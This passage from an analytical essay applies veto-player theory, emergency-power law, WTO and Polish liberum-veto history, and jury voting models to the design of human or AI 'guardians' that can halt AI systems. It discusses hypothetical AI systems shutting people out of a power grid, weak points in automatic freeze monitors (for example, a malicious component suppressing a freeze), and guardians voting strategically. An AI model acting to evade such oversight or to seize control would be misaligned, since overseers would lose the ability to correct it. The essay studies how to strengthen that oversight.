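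Expiry creates another danger. If the talks fail and every chip locks down, each approver can demand large concessions in return for its signature. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything, disabling everyone else's chips while it kept using its own.

Aarne and Petrie included extensions to prevent this kind of hostage-taking, but it is hard to decide how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, a state could join the others in signing stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could refuse an extension together to force concessions from the third. Some people might welcome that leverage if the two used it to win stricter safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits.

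Chips could also prove to others which rules they were running, although an owner might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy would be to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures, so that the state could not secretly approve two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to further research.

They also considered letting *k* of *n* votes approve new rules. States with enough votes between them could then act together against another state, for example by slowing down the type of chip it mainly uses. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, whatever the advantages of a looser rule.

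A baseline that always allowed small computations would make expiry less drastic than a complete lock-down. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If it also allowed most uses other than research on new AI, the approvers might not need extensions. But such a baseline would be hard to enforce on early chips, and major states would probably not accept an indefinite bar on developing advanced AI.

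The scheme could also start from the strictest position. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a major accident, the first rules might forbid all large computations, and the approvers could then add exceptions for kinds of work they knew to be safe. This is close to requiring consent for each loss of control. Yet even this default could weaken without anyone relaxing the rules. As programmers learn to do more with less computing power, a computation small enough to escape the ban might become dangerous.

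### How the fallback changes what guardians accept

Veto-player theory lets us compare different defaults for the same guardians. Suppose the rules set a control level of 4 and are about to expire. The guardians' preferred levels are still 2, 5 and 9, and each guardian compares a proposal with what will happen if they fail to agree.

| What happens without agreement | What all three guardians can agree on |
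|---|---|
| The rules stay at 4 | Nothing |
| Protection lapses and control falls to 0 | Levels between 0 and 4 |
| AI systems lock down and control rises to 10 | Levels between 8 and 10 |

If the fallback is 10, the guardian at 2 can no longer protect a low level of control by refusing every proposal. It prefers 8.1 to 10, so it has to accept a level well above the one it has been defending. The guardian at 9 now has the strongest position because it is only one point away from the fallback. If the fallback is 0, even the old level of 4 becomes hard to keep. The guardian at 2 is equally far from 0 and 4, so it has no reason to renew the rules. Expiry therefore protects human control only if it leads to a stricter rule.

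Adding Aarne and Petrie's majority extension would undo most of this effect. The guardian at 5 would rather keep human control at 4, one point from its ideal, than let the rules expire and end up above 8. The guardian at 2 agrees, so the two can extend the old rules every three months. Human control then stays at 4, as it did before the rules could expire.

A milder baseline could avoid this problem. If expiry raised control only to 5.5, the guardians at 5 and 9 would both prefer expiry to an extension. The old rules would lapse, and control would settle at 5.5 because no later change could satisfy all three guardians. Any baseline between 4 and 6 would have the same effect. Guardians are more likely to extend the old rules when the fallback is severe, even though a severe fallback looks more protective.

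This calculation treats lock-down as a high level of human control. In practice, lock-down might also shut hospitals or cut off payments, and all three guardians could then dislike it much more than the distances suggest. They would have a stronger reason to agree, but the guardian that minded lock-down least could demand more than the others.

### Emergency powers that need growing majorities

Expiry could also limit interventions themselves. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed something similar for governments. He argued that terrorist attacks would tempt politicians to restrict freedom permanently, though they would not destroy the American state. He wanted the government to be able to detain suspects briefly without the usual evidence, but he also wanted to make that power hard to keep.

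Under his plan, the executive could act alone for at most a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. Emergency powers would then end unless a majority of legislators approved them for another two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. In a chamber of 100 members, 41 could end the emergency at the 60 per cent stage, and 21 could end it at the 80 per cent stage.

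Ackerman gave several reasons for raising the threshold. Six months of detention disrupts a person's life far more than a week does. If a bare majority could keep renewing the powers, people might come to see them as normal, and a governing party might exploit the emergency to win an election. A president who will soon need votes from the opposition has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who were afraid to oppose the powers right after an attack could vote against them later, because they would already have shown that they took the danger seriously.

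Israel, which Ackerman gave as a contrast, has been under an official state of emergency since its foundation, and a simple majority in parliament can renew it indefinitely. The Roman Republic was stricter. Its consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but neither could appoint himself, and a dictator could serve for at most six months. Ackerman reports that none of about ninety dictators over three hundred years broke the time limit. He thought the office unsuitable for modern states because they have professional leaders, and it would be odd to replace them in the middle of a crisis.

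Ackerman recognised that officials might use new emergency powers for moderately serious problems simply because the powers existed. He also doubted that any legal design could protect civil liberties if attacks became very frequent, and he designed his plan for occasional ones. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he wrote that he was not committed to the exact figures. The principle that action is easy to start but ends by default matters more here than those figures.

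### A halt that becomes harder to renew

A guardian system could apply the same principle. With five guardians, any one of them might order a short halt to an AI system, and each renewal would need the consent of one more guardian. The periods below are only examples.

| Guardians who must consent | Length of this stage | Total length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 day | 1 day |
| Two | 3 days | 4 days |
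| Three | 7 days | 11 days |
| Four | 14 days | 25 days |
| Five | 30 days, renewable | 55 days or more |

Suppose an AI system begins to shut human operators out of a power grid. The guardian that notices can stop the system immediately and send its evidence to the others. If one of them refuses everything, the remaining four can continue the halt for 25 days, which might give people enough time to regain access. Under joint approval, that guardian's refusal would prevent the halt from starting.

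However, a guardian with the wrong aims could then stop any system for a day, and two could stop it for four days. Letting more guardians act alone would also cause more false alarms. Rome's limits suggest two precautions. The guardian that orders a halt should not take over the work of the system it has stopped. It also should not be able to order another halt on the same evidence when the first ends, or it could keep a system offline all year with 365 one-day orders.

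Ackerman's plan suits sudden threats much better than gradual disempowerment. He feared that a government would become too strong, so he made its interventions temporary. If the threat is a slow loss of human control, the loss resumes as soon as the intervention ends, so a 25-day halt would do almost nothing about a decline that takes 12 years.

For slow losses, designers could apply the growing majorities to the transfer of decisions instead. An AI system might need the consent of three of the five guardians to run a tax office for its first year, four for the second and all five from the third. But by the third year, the officials who used to run the office might have retired or forgotten how. Guardians could then approve another year just because going back had become too difficult, unless the office kept enough trained people to take over again.

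### Automatic freezes in AgentCity

A system could also halt a suspicious action without waiting for any guardian to consent. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for large groups of AI agents that work and trade on behalf of different owners. The agents would write their own working rules as contracts on a public blockchain, and ordinary software would carry them out. Humans would settle disputes and set the basic rules, which the agents could not change.

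A monitoring program would compare an agent's behaviour during a task with its usual behaviour, using two separate scorers to measure the difference. If they detected an anomaly, the program would automatically freeze the task and refer it to a panel of at least five people, who could lift the freeze or penalise the agent's owner. Ruan and Zhang describe the freeze as a safeguard for cases where the people in charge fail to respond. A deadlock on the panel would therefore leave the suspicious task frozen, whereas under joint approval a deadlock would let it continue.

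Ruan and Zhang had not properly tested the freezes when they published the paper. Their main experiments were still in progress, and they described all their claims as hypotheses. Small pilot studies with mock contracts had shown that the simulated economy could produce the intended conflicts between agents and that different systems of rules gave measurably different results. The pilots did not establish that freezes stop harmful agents or leave harmless ones alone.

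The planned main experiment has 200 agents and runs for 200 rounds. Halfway through, Ruan and Zhang intend to add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with good reputations and declare one completed project a failure. They will record how often the monitoring program flags a task, but only as a secondary measure. A program following fixed rules will stand in for the human panel, so even a successful result would provide little evidence of whether real people would review freezes carefully or lift them under pressure from the owners.

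The design also assumes that every economically important action passes through its contracts. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a malicious component might suppress part of the freeze mechanism, because both run in the same environment outside the blockchain. Gradual disempowerment is a more basic problem, because an AI system that approves loans accurately and at the bank's request is behaving normally and would not trigger a freeze. Automatic freezes might stop sabotage or falsified records, but they seem poorly suited to preventing losses of control that people choose.

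### Two defaults at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments bring disputes over trade, uses two different defaults for the same group of members. When a panel of experts rules on a dispute, its report passes unless every member objects, including the government that won, so the losing side cannot block it alone. But appointing judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, requires consensus, so a single member can prevent it.

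The United States has used this power to block new appointments to the Appellate Body, claiming that it exceeded its mandate. The body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, according to *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the ruling unresolved. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director general, told the newspaper that such a case "goes into the void". *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States itself appealed against a ruling on some of its tax credits.

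On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, which are still blocked. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States said it had identified 56 examples of the body departing from WTO agreements between 2000 and 2019. It rejected the argument that the body should operate fully while members discuss reform.

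Those discussions have achieved little. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that members have failed to narrow most of their differences in a broader reform process under way since 2022. A day of talks at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome. Members broadly agree that they should keep deciding by consensus, although this rule also lets one member hold up the appointments.

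At the November meeting, the United States also objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American import duties. World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* notes that members generally cannot block a second request, so the objection will probably only delay the case. The United States could therefore keep the Appellate Body empty for years but probably hold up a new panel only briefly. Its preferences and the number of members were the same in both cases, which supports the view that defaults matter.

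The comparison is imperfect, however, because leaving the Appellate Body empty affects every appeal, while blocking a panel affects only one case. A government might therefore fight harder over appointments even if appointments and panels had the same default. The automatic passage of reports may also have worsened the conflict over appointments. A government that believed the judges were exceeding their powers could not veto their rulings, so it had more reason to use the veto it still had. If this interpretation of American policy is right, guardians who lose a veto at one stage may look for another.

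The damage has also been partial. Members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026, and Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system is not functioning. In 2020, a group including China, Brazil and the European Union set up an alternative that lets its members take appeals to arbitration. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reported that 61 WTO members had joined and that the arrangement had resolved two appeals. Over the previous two years, five panel reports had also passed without an appeal, and the governments involved had resolved eight other disputes themselves. But the European Union still maintains, in EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019.

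Guardians could reproduce this weakness by changing the default for one decision but not for another that it depends on. Suppose a disagreement automatically freezes any transfer of power to AI, but a review board must confirm the freeze within 30 days. If every guardian must approve the board's members, the guardian at 2 could keep the board empty and let every freeze lapse. Designers could prevent this by letting members serve until someone replaces them, or by keeping a freeze in force whenever the board has too few members to meet.

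The WTO could make a similar change by treating a panel's report as final. Members discussed that option at an information session in October 2026. But if they keep deciding by consensus, a government that benefits from the deadlock can block the reform. Guardians would face the same obstacle if they tried to change a bad default after one of them had started to benefit from it.

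## How well the theory predicts policy change in governments

The WTO's deadlock over judges fits veto-player theory, but a fair test must also count cases in which actors who disagreed still changed policy. Supporters and opponents of joint approval both assume that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. Political scientists have tested this assumption mainly by counting the laws and reforms that governments pass.

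### Labour laws in Western Europe

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) studied significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He found 75 of them in an international database and an encyclopedia of labour law.

The veto players were mainly the parties in government. Tsebelis used expert ratings to place each party on a left-right scale, then measured the distance between the two outermost parties in each coalition. On a single scale, parties between those two add no further constraint on policy change. He also considered how long each government lasted and how far it stood from its predecessor. A government that stays longer has time to pass more laws, and one that disagrees with the previous government has more to change.

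Coalitions whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. According to Ganghof, the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. He also noted that the result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which held office for a very long time. Without those four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

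Researchers running tests like this one also have trouble locating the status quo, which can decide the outcome. Guardians at 2, 5 and 9 can agree to change a status quo of 1 but not one of 4. Tsebelis explained that a new law on safety at work might also alter sick pay or maternity leave, so researchers cannot always say in advance which older rules it will replace. He therefore predicted the average amount of change across all possible starting points.

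Budgets allow a sharper test because in some countries last year's budget continues if no new one passes. Kathleen Bawn used this approach to study German spending, and her results supported the theory. AI guardians would be more like the budget case if their designers specified what happens when the guardians fail to agree.

### A larger test with a weaker result

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used far more data in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They recorded about 5,600 changes to social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen countries from about 1985 to 2005. They relied mainly on the Economist Intelligence Unit's regular country reports, which they checked against OECD reports. Governments made about 18 such changes a year on average.

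Angelova and colleagues took party positions from election manifestos and again measured the distance between the outermost governing parties. They controlled for recessions, very high unemployment, elections, the government's remaining time in office and its distance from recent predecessors. They also compared years within the same country so that lasting differences between countries, such as a powerful second chamber, would not distort the result.

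The table gives their estimates. The two measures of distance use the same left-right scale, on which the widest coalition spanned about 4.6 points.

| Factor | Change in reforms per year | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A recession | +3.4 | +1.1 to +5.7 |
| One more point between a government and its recent predecessors | +1.9 | +0.7 to +3.1 |
| One more point between governing parties, all governments | −0.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |
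| One more point between governing parties, minimal winning cabinets | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| One more point between governing parties, other governments | +0.5 | −0.7 to +1.7 |

Across all governments, distance between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. The theory held only for minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any one party left. Among these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year for the most united cabinets to 14 for the most divided.

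The exception makes sense, because only in a minimal winning cabinet is the consent of every governing party necessary and sufficient. An oversized coalition has at least one party it doesn't need for a majority, and the other parties can outvote that one. A minority government needs votes from the opposition. Tsebelis had nevertheless counted every governing party as a veto player and left out the opposition. He argued that overruling a partner damages a coalition even when the other parties have enough votes, and that minority governments usually sit near the centre and can choose their allies. The political scientist Kaare Strøm replied that a small surplus party has little to gain by resigning, so its threats are less effective.

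When researchers divide their data after failing to find an overall effect, an effect in one subgroup may be due to chance. Here the researchers had a reason for the division, and Tsebelis's study of labour laws had already found the same pattern, with a significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets. But the two studies cover many of the same countries and some of the same years, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

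Joint approval resembles a minimal winning cabinet, since every guardian must consent and their consent is enough. A four-of-five rule is more like an oversized coalition. The strongest European evidence therefore comes from the type of government most like joint approval. But Angelova and colleagues counted each measure in a package separately, so their figures show how often governments acted, while Tsebelis's theory is mainly about how far each reform went.

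Other tests have had mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, found that veto players limited how far ministers could move labour-market policy towards their own parties' goals in industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000. Tsebelis and Eric Chang found that budgets in nineteen rich countries changed less when veto players' positions were further apart. But Bernhard Boockmann found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 international labour conventions. Conley and Bekafigo's *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010) found at most a slight effect on important Irish legislation, and argued that Irish parties and institutions do not fit the theory's assumptions well. Joel Hellman even concluded that, in countries leaving communism, governments with more parties made larger economic reforms.

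### Divided government in the United States

The best-known evidence against the theory comes from the United States. The theory predicts fewer major laws under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress, because the veto players should be further apart. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew listed 267 important laws passed between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed an average of 12.8 of them per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government, a difference too small to support the prediction.

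Tsebelis replied that the filibuster keeps the Senate divided whichever party wins elections. A major bill needs 60 votes in practice, and the minority party had held at least 40 seats since 1979, so passing one required some support from both parties. A president of either party was unlikely to veto such a bill, and Congress could probably override him if he did. Unified and divided government would therefore produce similar numbers of laws.

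This explanation relies on a Senate rule that anyone could have identified before Mayhew counted the laws, which makes it more convincing than one that relies on an obstacle found afterwards. But the three-fifths rule dates only from 1975, and most of the laws Mayhew counted are older. Before then, ending a filibuster took a larger majority, two-thirds, yet senators filibustered much less often. The explanation therefore fits the later years better than the earlier ones.

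Mayhew's count also leaves out how many issues Congress faced. If Congress passes 12 major laws, it leaves 40 per cent of major issues unresolved when there are 20 of them, but 70 per cent when there are 40. Sarah Binder, in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), used newspaper editorials to identify the important issues before each Congress and calculated the share that ended without a law. Her results suggest that conflict within Congress, including differences between the House and the Senate, matters at least as much as conflict between Congress and the president.

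Binder's result is more favourable to veto-player theory than Mayhew's, because the two chambers are separate veto players and can disagree even when one party controls both. It also suggests that the number of interventions a guardian system approves would tell us little unless we knew how many threats it faced. Binder's count left out issues that no editor noticed, and a guardian system's records could miss a slow loss of human control in the same way.

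### Europe's move to majority voting

A change in the voting rule is another way to test the theory, because many of the actors stay the same. The European Community passed a burst of single-market laws after the Single European Act moved it from unanimity to regular majority voting, which fits the theory.

Other changes could have produced much of that burst. The European Commission had already published a plan in 1985 for nearly 300 measures by 1992. *1992: Recasting the European Bargain* (Wayne Sandholtz and John Zysman, 1989) stressed the Commission's leadership, the support of large firms and the fear of falling behind Japan and the United States. *Negotiating the Single European Act* (Andrew Moravcsik, 1991) put more weight on the governments of France, Germany and Britain, whose economic policies had become more similar.

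If Moravcsik is right, it is hard to separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the distance between the governments' preferences. The Act needed every government's consent, and the governments may have given up their vetoes because they already agreed on most of what would follow. In that case, much of it might also have passed under unanimity.

The Act kept unanimity for taxes and the free movement of people, so subjects with and without a veto can be compared for the same governments in the same years. Progress on removing passport checks was slow enough that a smaller group of countries made their own agreement at Schengen, outside the Community's rules. This again fits the theory, but governments had kept their vetoes on the subjects that divided them most, so the disagreement itself may explain the slow progress. Designers of a guardian system would face the same problem if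 they relaxed joint approval only for uncontroversial interventions and then found that those went ahead more quickly.

A prediction made before the event is more informative. According to a review of *Veto Players* published by the Independent Institute, Tsebelis predicted that the changes in the Nice Treaty would make European policy more stable and shift power to officials and courts. But ten countries joined the EU in 2004, the year after the treaty took effect, so testing this forecast would not isolate the effect of the voting rules.

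### The liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had one of the strictest veto rules on record. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had agreed. Historians usually date the first such case to 1652. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed laws. Russia, Prussia and Austria later divided the country among themselves, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state.

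The theory would predict this deadlock, but the veto rule alone does not explain the country's collapse. The Sejm had expected unanimity long before 1652 and had still passed laws, because the majority usually persuaded or pressed objectors to give way. Historians also point to ruinous wars, a small army, elected kings with foreign interests, and rivalry among great landowners, who controlled many of the deputies. Russia and Prussia benefited from a weak neighbour and worked to keep the veto in force, and foreign envoys paid deputies to use it.

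Those payments show that an outsider can buy a refusal as well as consent. Under joint approval, an attacker who wanted to prevent an intervention would need to corrupt or deceive only the most vulnerable guardian. Under the Polish rule, one objection also destroyed unrelated laws along with the one in dispute. Joint approval can avoid this if guardians vote on each intervention separately.

Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, because a Sejm held under one decided by majority. In 1773 the three neighbouring powers, which could not risk a single deputy's veto, pressured the majority in a confederated Sejm into approving the first partition, which gave away part of the country. Majority rule also made reform possible. Another confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of 1791, which abolished the liberum veto, but Russia invaded the next year.

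### Whether the theory explains or only redescribes

Each of these cases leaves room to argue about who held a veto and what they wanted. Ganghof thought this was the theory's main weakness, because a researcher who can choose the veto players after seeing the result can nearly always find a set that fits. His example was British pension reform, in which a powerful government made concessions although it seemed to face no veto player. Giuliano Bonoli explained the concessions by splitting the government into separate players, but ministers may also have learned that their first plan would lose votes or strain the budget.

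Parties' left-right positions are a poor guide to what they want on a particular policy. Ganghof distinguished the outcomes people want from the policies they expect to produce them. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also cut theirs, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis cited them as governments that adapted easily because they had few veto players. Ganghof replied that the American cuts had probably changed finance ministers' beliefs about which tax rates would work. If the veto players within each country also came to share these beliefs, the number of veto players would no longer matter. The Australian government also needed the consent of the Senate, an extra veto player, and still made large cuts.

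Actors who want the same outcome can disagree about policy because they work under different constraints. German parties and constitutional judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties also have to raise revenue and win elections, so they make exceptions, which the judges may strike down. Tsebelis expected parties to appoint judges whose positions lay among their own, which would make the court an absorbed veto player, one that adds no further limit on policy change. Agreement on the tax principle did not make the court absorbed in this sense. Two AI guardians that both want to preserve human control could likewise disagree if one may consider only legal authority and the other must also consider hospital waiting times.

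Veto players with the same formal power may also use it differently. In Australia, small parties have often held the deciding votes in the Senate. They have almost no chance of forming a government, so they gain little by making one fail, and voters may punish them for obstruction. Drawing on evidence from 21 democracies, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) argue in *Equilibrium Veto Players* that institutions with equal formal vetoes constrain lawmaking to different degrees.

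Ganghof described one such difference with a "sacrifice ratio". This is the greatest distance from an actor's ideal point at which the actor will accept a new policy, divided by the distance from that ideal point to the status quo. In the basic theory the ratio is 1, because actors accept any improvement. An opposition party might have a ratio of 0.6 if it expects voters to credit the government for a reform.

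With a status quo of 1 and a ratio of 0.6, the guardian at 2 would accept levels between 1.4 and 2.6, while the guardian at 9 would insist on at least 4.2. They could not agree on any change, although both want more protection and under the basic theory they could agree on any level between 1 and 3. A ratio above 1 makes change easier, as when some coalition partners accept small losses to keep a government working. If the guardian at 2 had a ratio of 1.2, it would let the others raise a status quo of 4 to as much as 4.4, whereas under the basic theory it would block any increase.

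Ganghof doubted that Tsebelis's study of labour laws could have disproved veto-player theory, because researchers would probably have blamed a negative result on the study's crude measure of party positions. He therefore thought the theory might work better as a framework that yields testable claims only when someone adds assumptions about what the actors want.

The larger European test partly supports him. After finding that distance had no effect across all governments, Angelova and colleagues called for a more precise definition of veto players. But the data could have contradicted their narrower claim about minimal winning cabinets, and did not. Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini also improved the theory's performance considerably by counting opposition parties that support a minority government as veto players. These results suggest that the theory predicts best where researchers can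 tell beforehand whose consent is required.

### What carries over to guardians

Joint approval removes some of this doubt, since a written rule would list the guardians and require each one's consent, so nobody would have to guess whether one could be ignored the way a surplus party might be. Designers would still have to check whether someone outside the list, such as a cloud provider that has to carry out an intervention, could stop it.

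The European estimates do not show how often guardians would fail to agree. Even the most divided minimal winning cabinets were predicted to pass 14 reforms a year. Parties usually choose partners they can work with, so few coalitions in the record combine parties that could agree on almost nothing. If builders or governments each appointed a guardian without regard to the others, the range of positions could be wider than in any cabinet Angelova and colleagues studied.

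Elections also make governments more changeable than a fixed set of guardians, because they replace veto players. A new government tends to pass more reforms the more it differs from the old one. Without this turnover, a deadlock among guardians could last longer. But governments in the European data passed about a fifth fewer reforms in election years, and guardians have no campaign to distract them and no voters to impress by blocking a rival's success.

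Party leaders can bargain across many subjects and persuade their members to accept the result. A coalition partner may concede on pensions in return for a ministry or support on schools. Guardians that judge each intervention separately could not compensate one another this way, so they would fit the basic theory more closely than parties do. Designers could let them trade, but a guardian that accepted a weak safeguard for elections in exchange for a strong one for banks might leave people worse protected than if it had refused.

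## Whether AI guardians would disagree, and how often they would err

A guardian may refuse an intervention because it wants something different from the others or because it does not believe that the threat is real. Suppose an AI system appears to be shutting people out of a power grid. One guardian might believe the report but think the grid runs better without people. Another might want people back in charge but suspect a faulty sensor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its general account of how control fails, separating conflicts between the goals of a system's parts from failures in sensing and decision-making, such as distorted signals or rigid reasoning.

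Better evidence can persuade a guardian that suspects a faulty sensor, but not one that welcomes the result. Designers could use test cases with known facts to help tell the two apart, but in a real case a guardian with unusual aims could always claim that the evidence was weak.

### How far apart guardians' aims might be

Guardians that want nearly the same thing seldom block one another, but they add little protection. Suppose three guardians want human control at 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If control falls to 4, they can agree to raise it to almost 10. The guardian at 8 is absorbed, meaning that removing it would not change what the group can approve.

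If a flaw in training lowered all three guardians' ideals by six points, to 1, 2 and 3, they would approve any cut from a control level of 8, even to 0. A fourth guardian at 9 that escaped the flaw would veto every cut. But if the three had kept their sound ideals of 7, 8 and 9 and control stood at 4, a fourth guardian at 2 would veto any increase. A guardian whose ideal is far from the others' can therefore block their good decisions as well as their mistakes, and its builders cannot know in advance which it will do.

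Guardians could disagree if each owner trained its guardian to suit its own interests, or if the guardians had different mandates. For example, a guardian responsible only for elections might accept a hospital that AI runs almost entirely, while one responsible for patients' right to a human decision would object.

Separate training may create less distance between guardians than one would expect. In a survey reported by The Decoder, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave language models moral dilemmas. Most models were unsure about the ambiguous ones, but GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, each from a different company, had clear preferences and largely agreed. The researchers attributed this to the training that companies use to fit their models to human preferences. If guardians were trained similarly, their aims might be closer together than their owners' aims.

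But models do not agree about everything. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people who differed in characteristics covered by discrimination laws. All nine showed significant biases, but their preferences varied with the type of model and the dilemma. Open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. Neither study measured models' views on how much control people should keep over collective decisions, so the distance between real guardians is still unknown.

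Ideally, guardians would all aim to protect people but make independent mistakes. This is hard because aims and mistakes both depend heavily on training. Training the guardians alike would make their aims more similar but could also give them the same blind spots, while training them differently could make both their aims and their blind spots differ.

### Five guardians judging whether a threat is real

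To isolate mistakes about evidence, suppose five guardians all want to stop real dangers and leave safe systems alone. Each misses 10 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases, and their errors are independent. These rates are illustrative.

Under joint approval, the group stops a real danger only if all five guardians recognise it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The group therefore misses about 41 per cent of real dangers, while each guardian alone misses 10 per cent. The group intervenes wrongly only if all five raise a false alarm in the same case, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

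For other rules, let *a* be the probability that one guardian raises the alarm, which is 0.9 in a dangerous case and 0.05 in a safe one. If *k* of the five must agree, the group acts with probability

Σ C(5, *j*) · *a*^*j* · (1 − *a*)^(5 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = 5

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* guardians from five. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous.

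| Guardians who must agree | Real dangers missed | Safe cases with a wrongful intervention | Missed out of 10 dangers | Wrongful interventions in 9,990 safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001% | 22.6% | 0.0001 | 2,260 |
| Two | 0.05% | 2.3% | 0.005 | 226 |
| Three | 0.86% | 0.12% | 0.09 | 12 |
| Four | 8.1% | 0.003% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All five | 41% | 0.00003% | 4.1 | 0.003 |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), where fallible managers decide which projects an organisation should accept. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of one manager after another. In a polyarchy, a project needs only one approval, so a project that one manager rejects can go to another. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which works better depends on how common good projects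 are and how much the organisation gains from good projects and loses from bad ones.

Joint approval is a hierarchy in this sense, so its value depends on how often guardians face real threats. If most proposed interventions respond to real dangers, joint approval's 41 per cent miss rate is a serious failure. If only 10 cases in 10,000 are dangerous, false alarms matter much more. A three-of-five rule would then lead to about 12 wrongful interventions and 10 justified ones.

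With these figures, a four-of-five rule has a lower expected loss than joint approval unless a wrongful intervention is more than about 11 times as bad as a missed danger. It also has a lower expected loss than a three-of-five rule unless a missed danger is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful intervention. Other error rates would change these thresholds.

Designers could also let each guardian raise the alarm on weaker evidence. Suppose each then missed only 1 per cent of dangers but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of safe cases. Under joint approval, the five would miss 4.9 per cent of dangers and intervene wrongly in 0.24 per cent of safe cases. But these guardians would be unsuitable if any one of them could also order a halt, because at least one of the five would raise a false alarm in 83 per cent of safe cases.

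### Guardians that anticipate one another's votes

The calculation so far assumes that each guardian votes according to what it has seen. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) why jurors might not, even if they all want the right verdict. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, if her vote matters, everyone else must have found the evidence convincing. She may then vote to convict despite her doubts.

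Guardians could reason the same way. Suppose half of the cases they vote on are dangerous, and each guardian thinks an intervention is right only if the danger is at least 90 per cent likely. One guardian sees no sign of danger. If the other four have each seen one independently, the odds that the danger is real are

(0.1 / 0.95) · (0.9 / 0.05)⁴ ≈ 11,050 to 1

The guardian should then vote to act, despite what it has seen. But if every guardian always did this, their votes would no longer reveal anything about the danger. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, jurors who doubt the defendant's guilt vote to convict only some of the time. For guardians, the probability *σ* that one votes to act after seeing no danger must leave it indifferent between the two votes:

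(0.1 / 0.95) · ((0.9 + 0.1*σ*) / (0.05 + 0.95*σ*))⁴ = 9

The 9 on the right is 90 per cent certainty expressed as odds. Solving the equation gives a *σ* of about 0.27. Joint approval then misses 32 per cent of real dangers and leads to wrongful interventions in 0.26 per cent of safe cases. Wrongful interventions are more than 8,000 times as frequent as when guardians voted according to what they had seen. Under a three-of-five rule, guardians in this example have no reason to vote against what they have seen, so the group makes fewer errors of both kinds, missing 0.86 per cent of real dangers and intervening wrongly in 0.12 per cent of safe cases.

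Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that adding jurors can increase the chance that a unanimous jury convicts an innocent person. Similarly, adding guardians might not make wrongful interventions rarer if each guardian relied more on the others. The temptation to rely on the others disappears when real dangers are very rare. If fewer than about 1 case in 1,200 is dangerous, the probability of danger is below 90 per cent even when four guardians raise alarms and one has seen nothing.

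The jurors in this model vote without talking to each other, whereas guardians under joint approval can examine the evidence together. If all five honestly reported what they had seen and required the same 90 per cent certainty, they would agree to act whenever at least three had seen a danger. Joint approval would then have the same low error rates as a three-of-five rule.

This solution works only if the guardians require similar levels of certainty. When three of the five have seen a danger, it is about 98.5 per cent likely to be real. If one guardian required 99 per cent, the group could not act until a fourth had seen the danger, and it would miss 8.1 per cent of dangers instead of 0.86 per cent. The strictest guardian therefore sets the standard of proof for the whole group, much as the most tolerant one sets the minimum level of human control. The others would also have a reason to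 report dangers they had not seen, which would make their evidence less trustworthy.

### When guardians make the same mistakes

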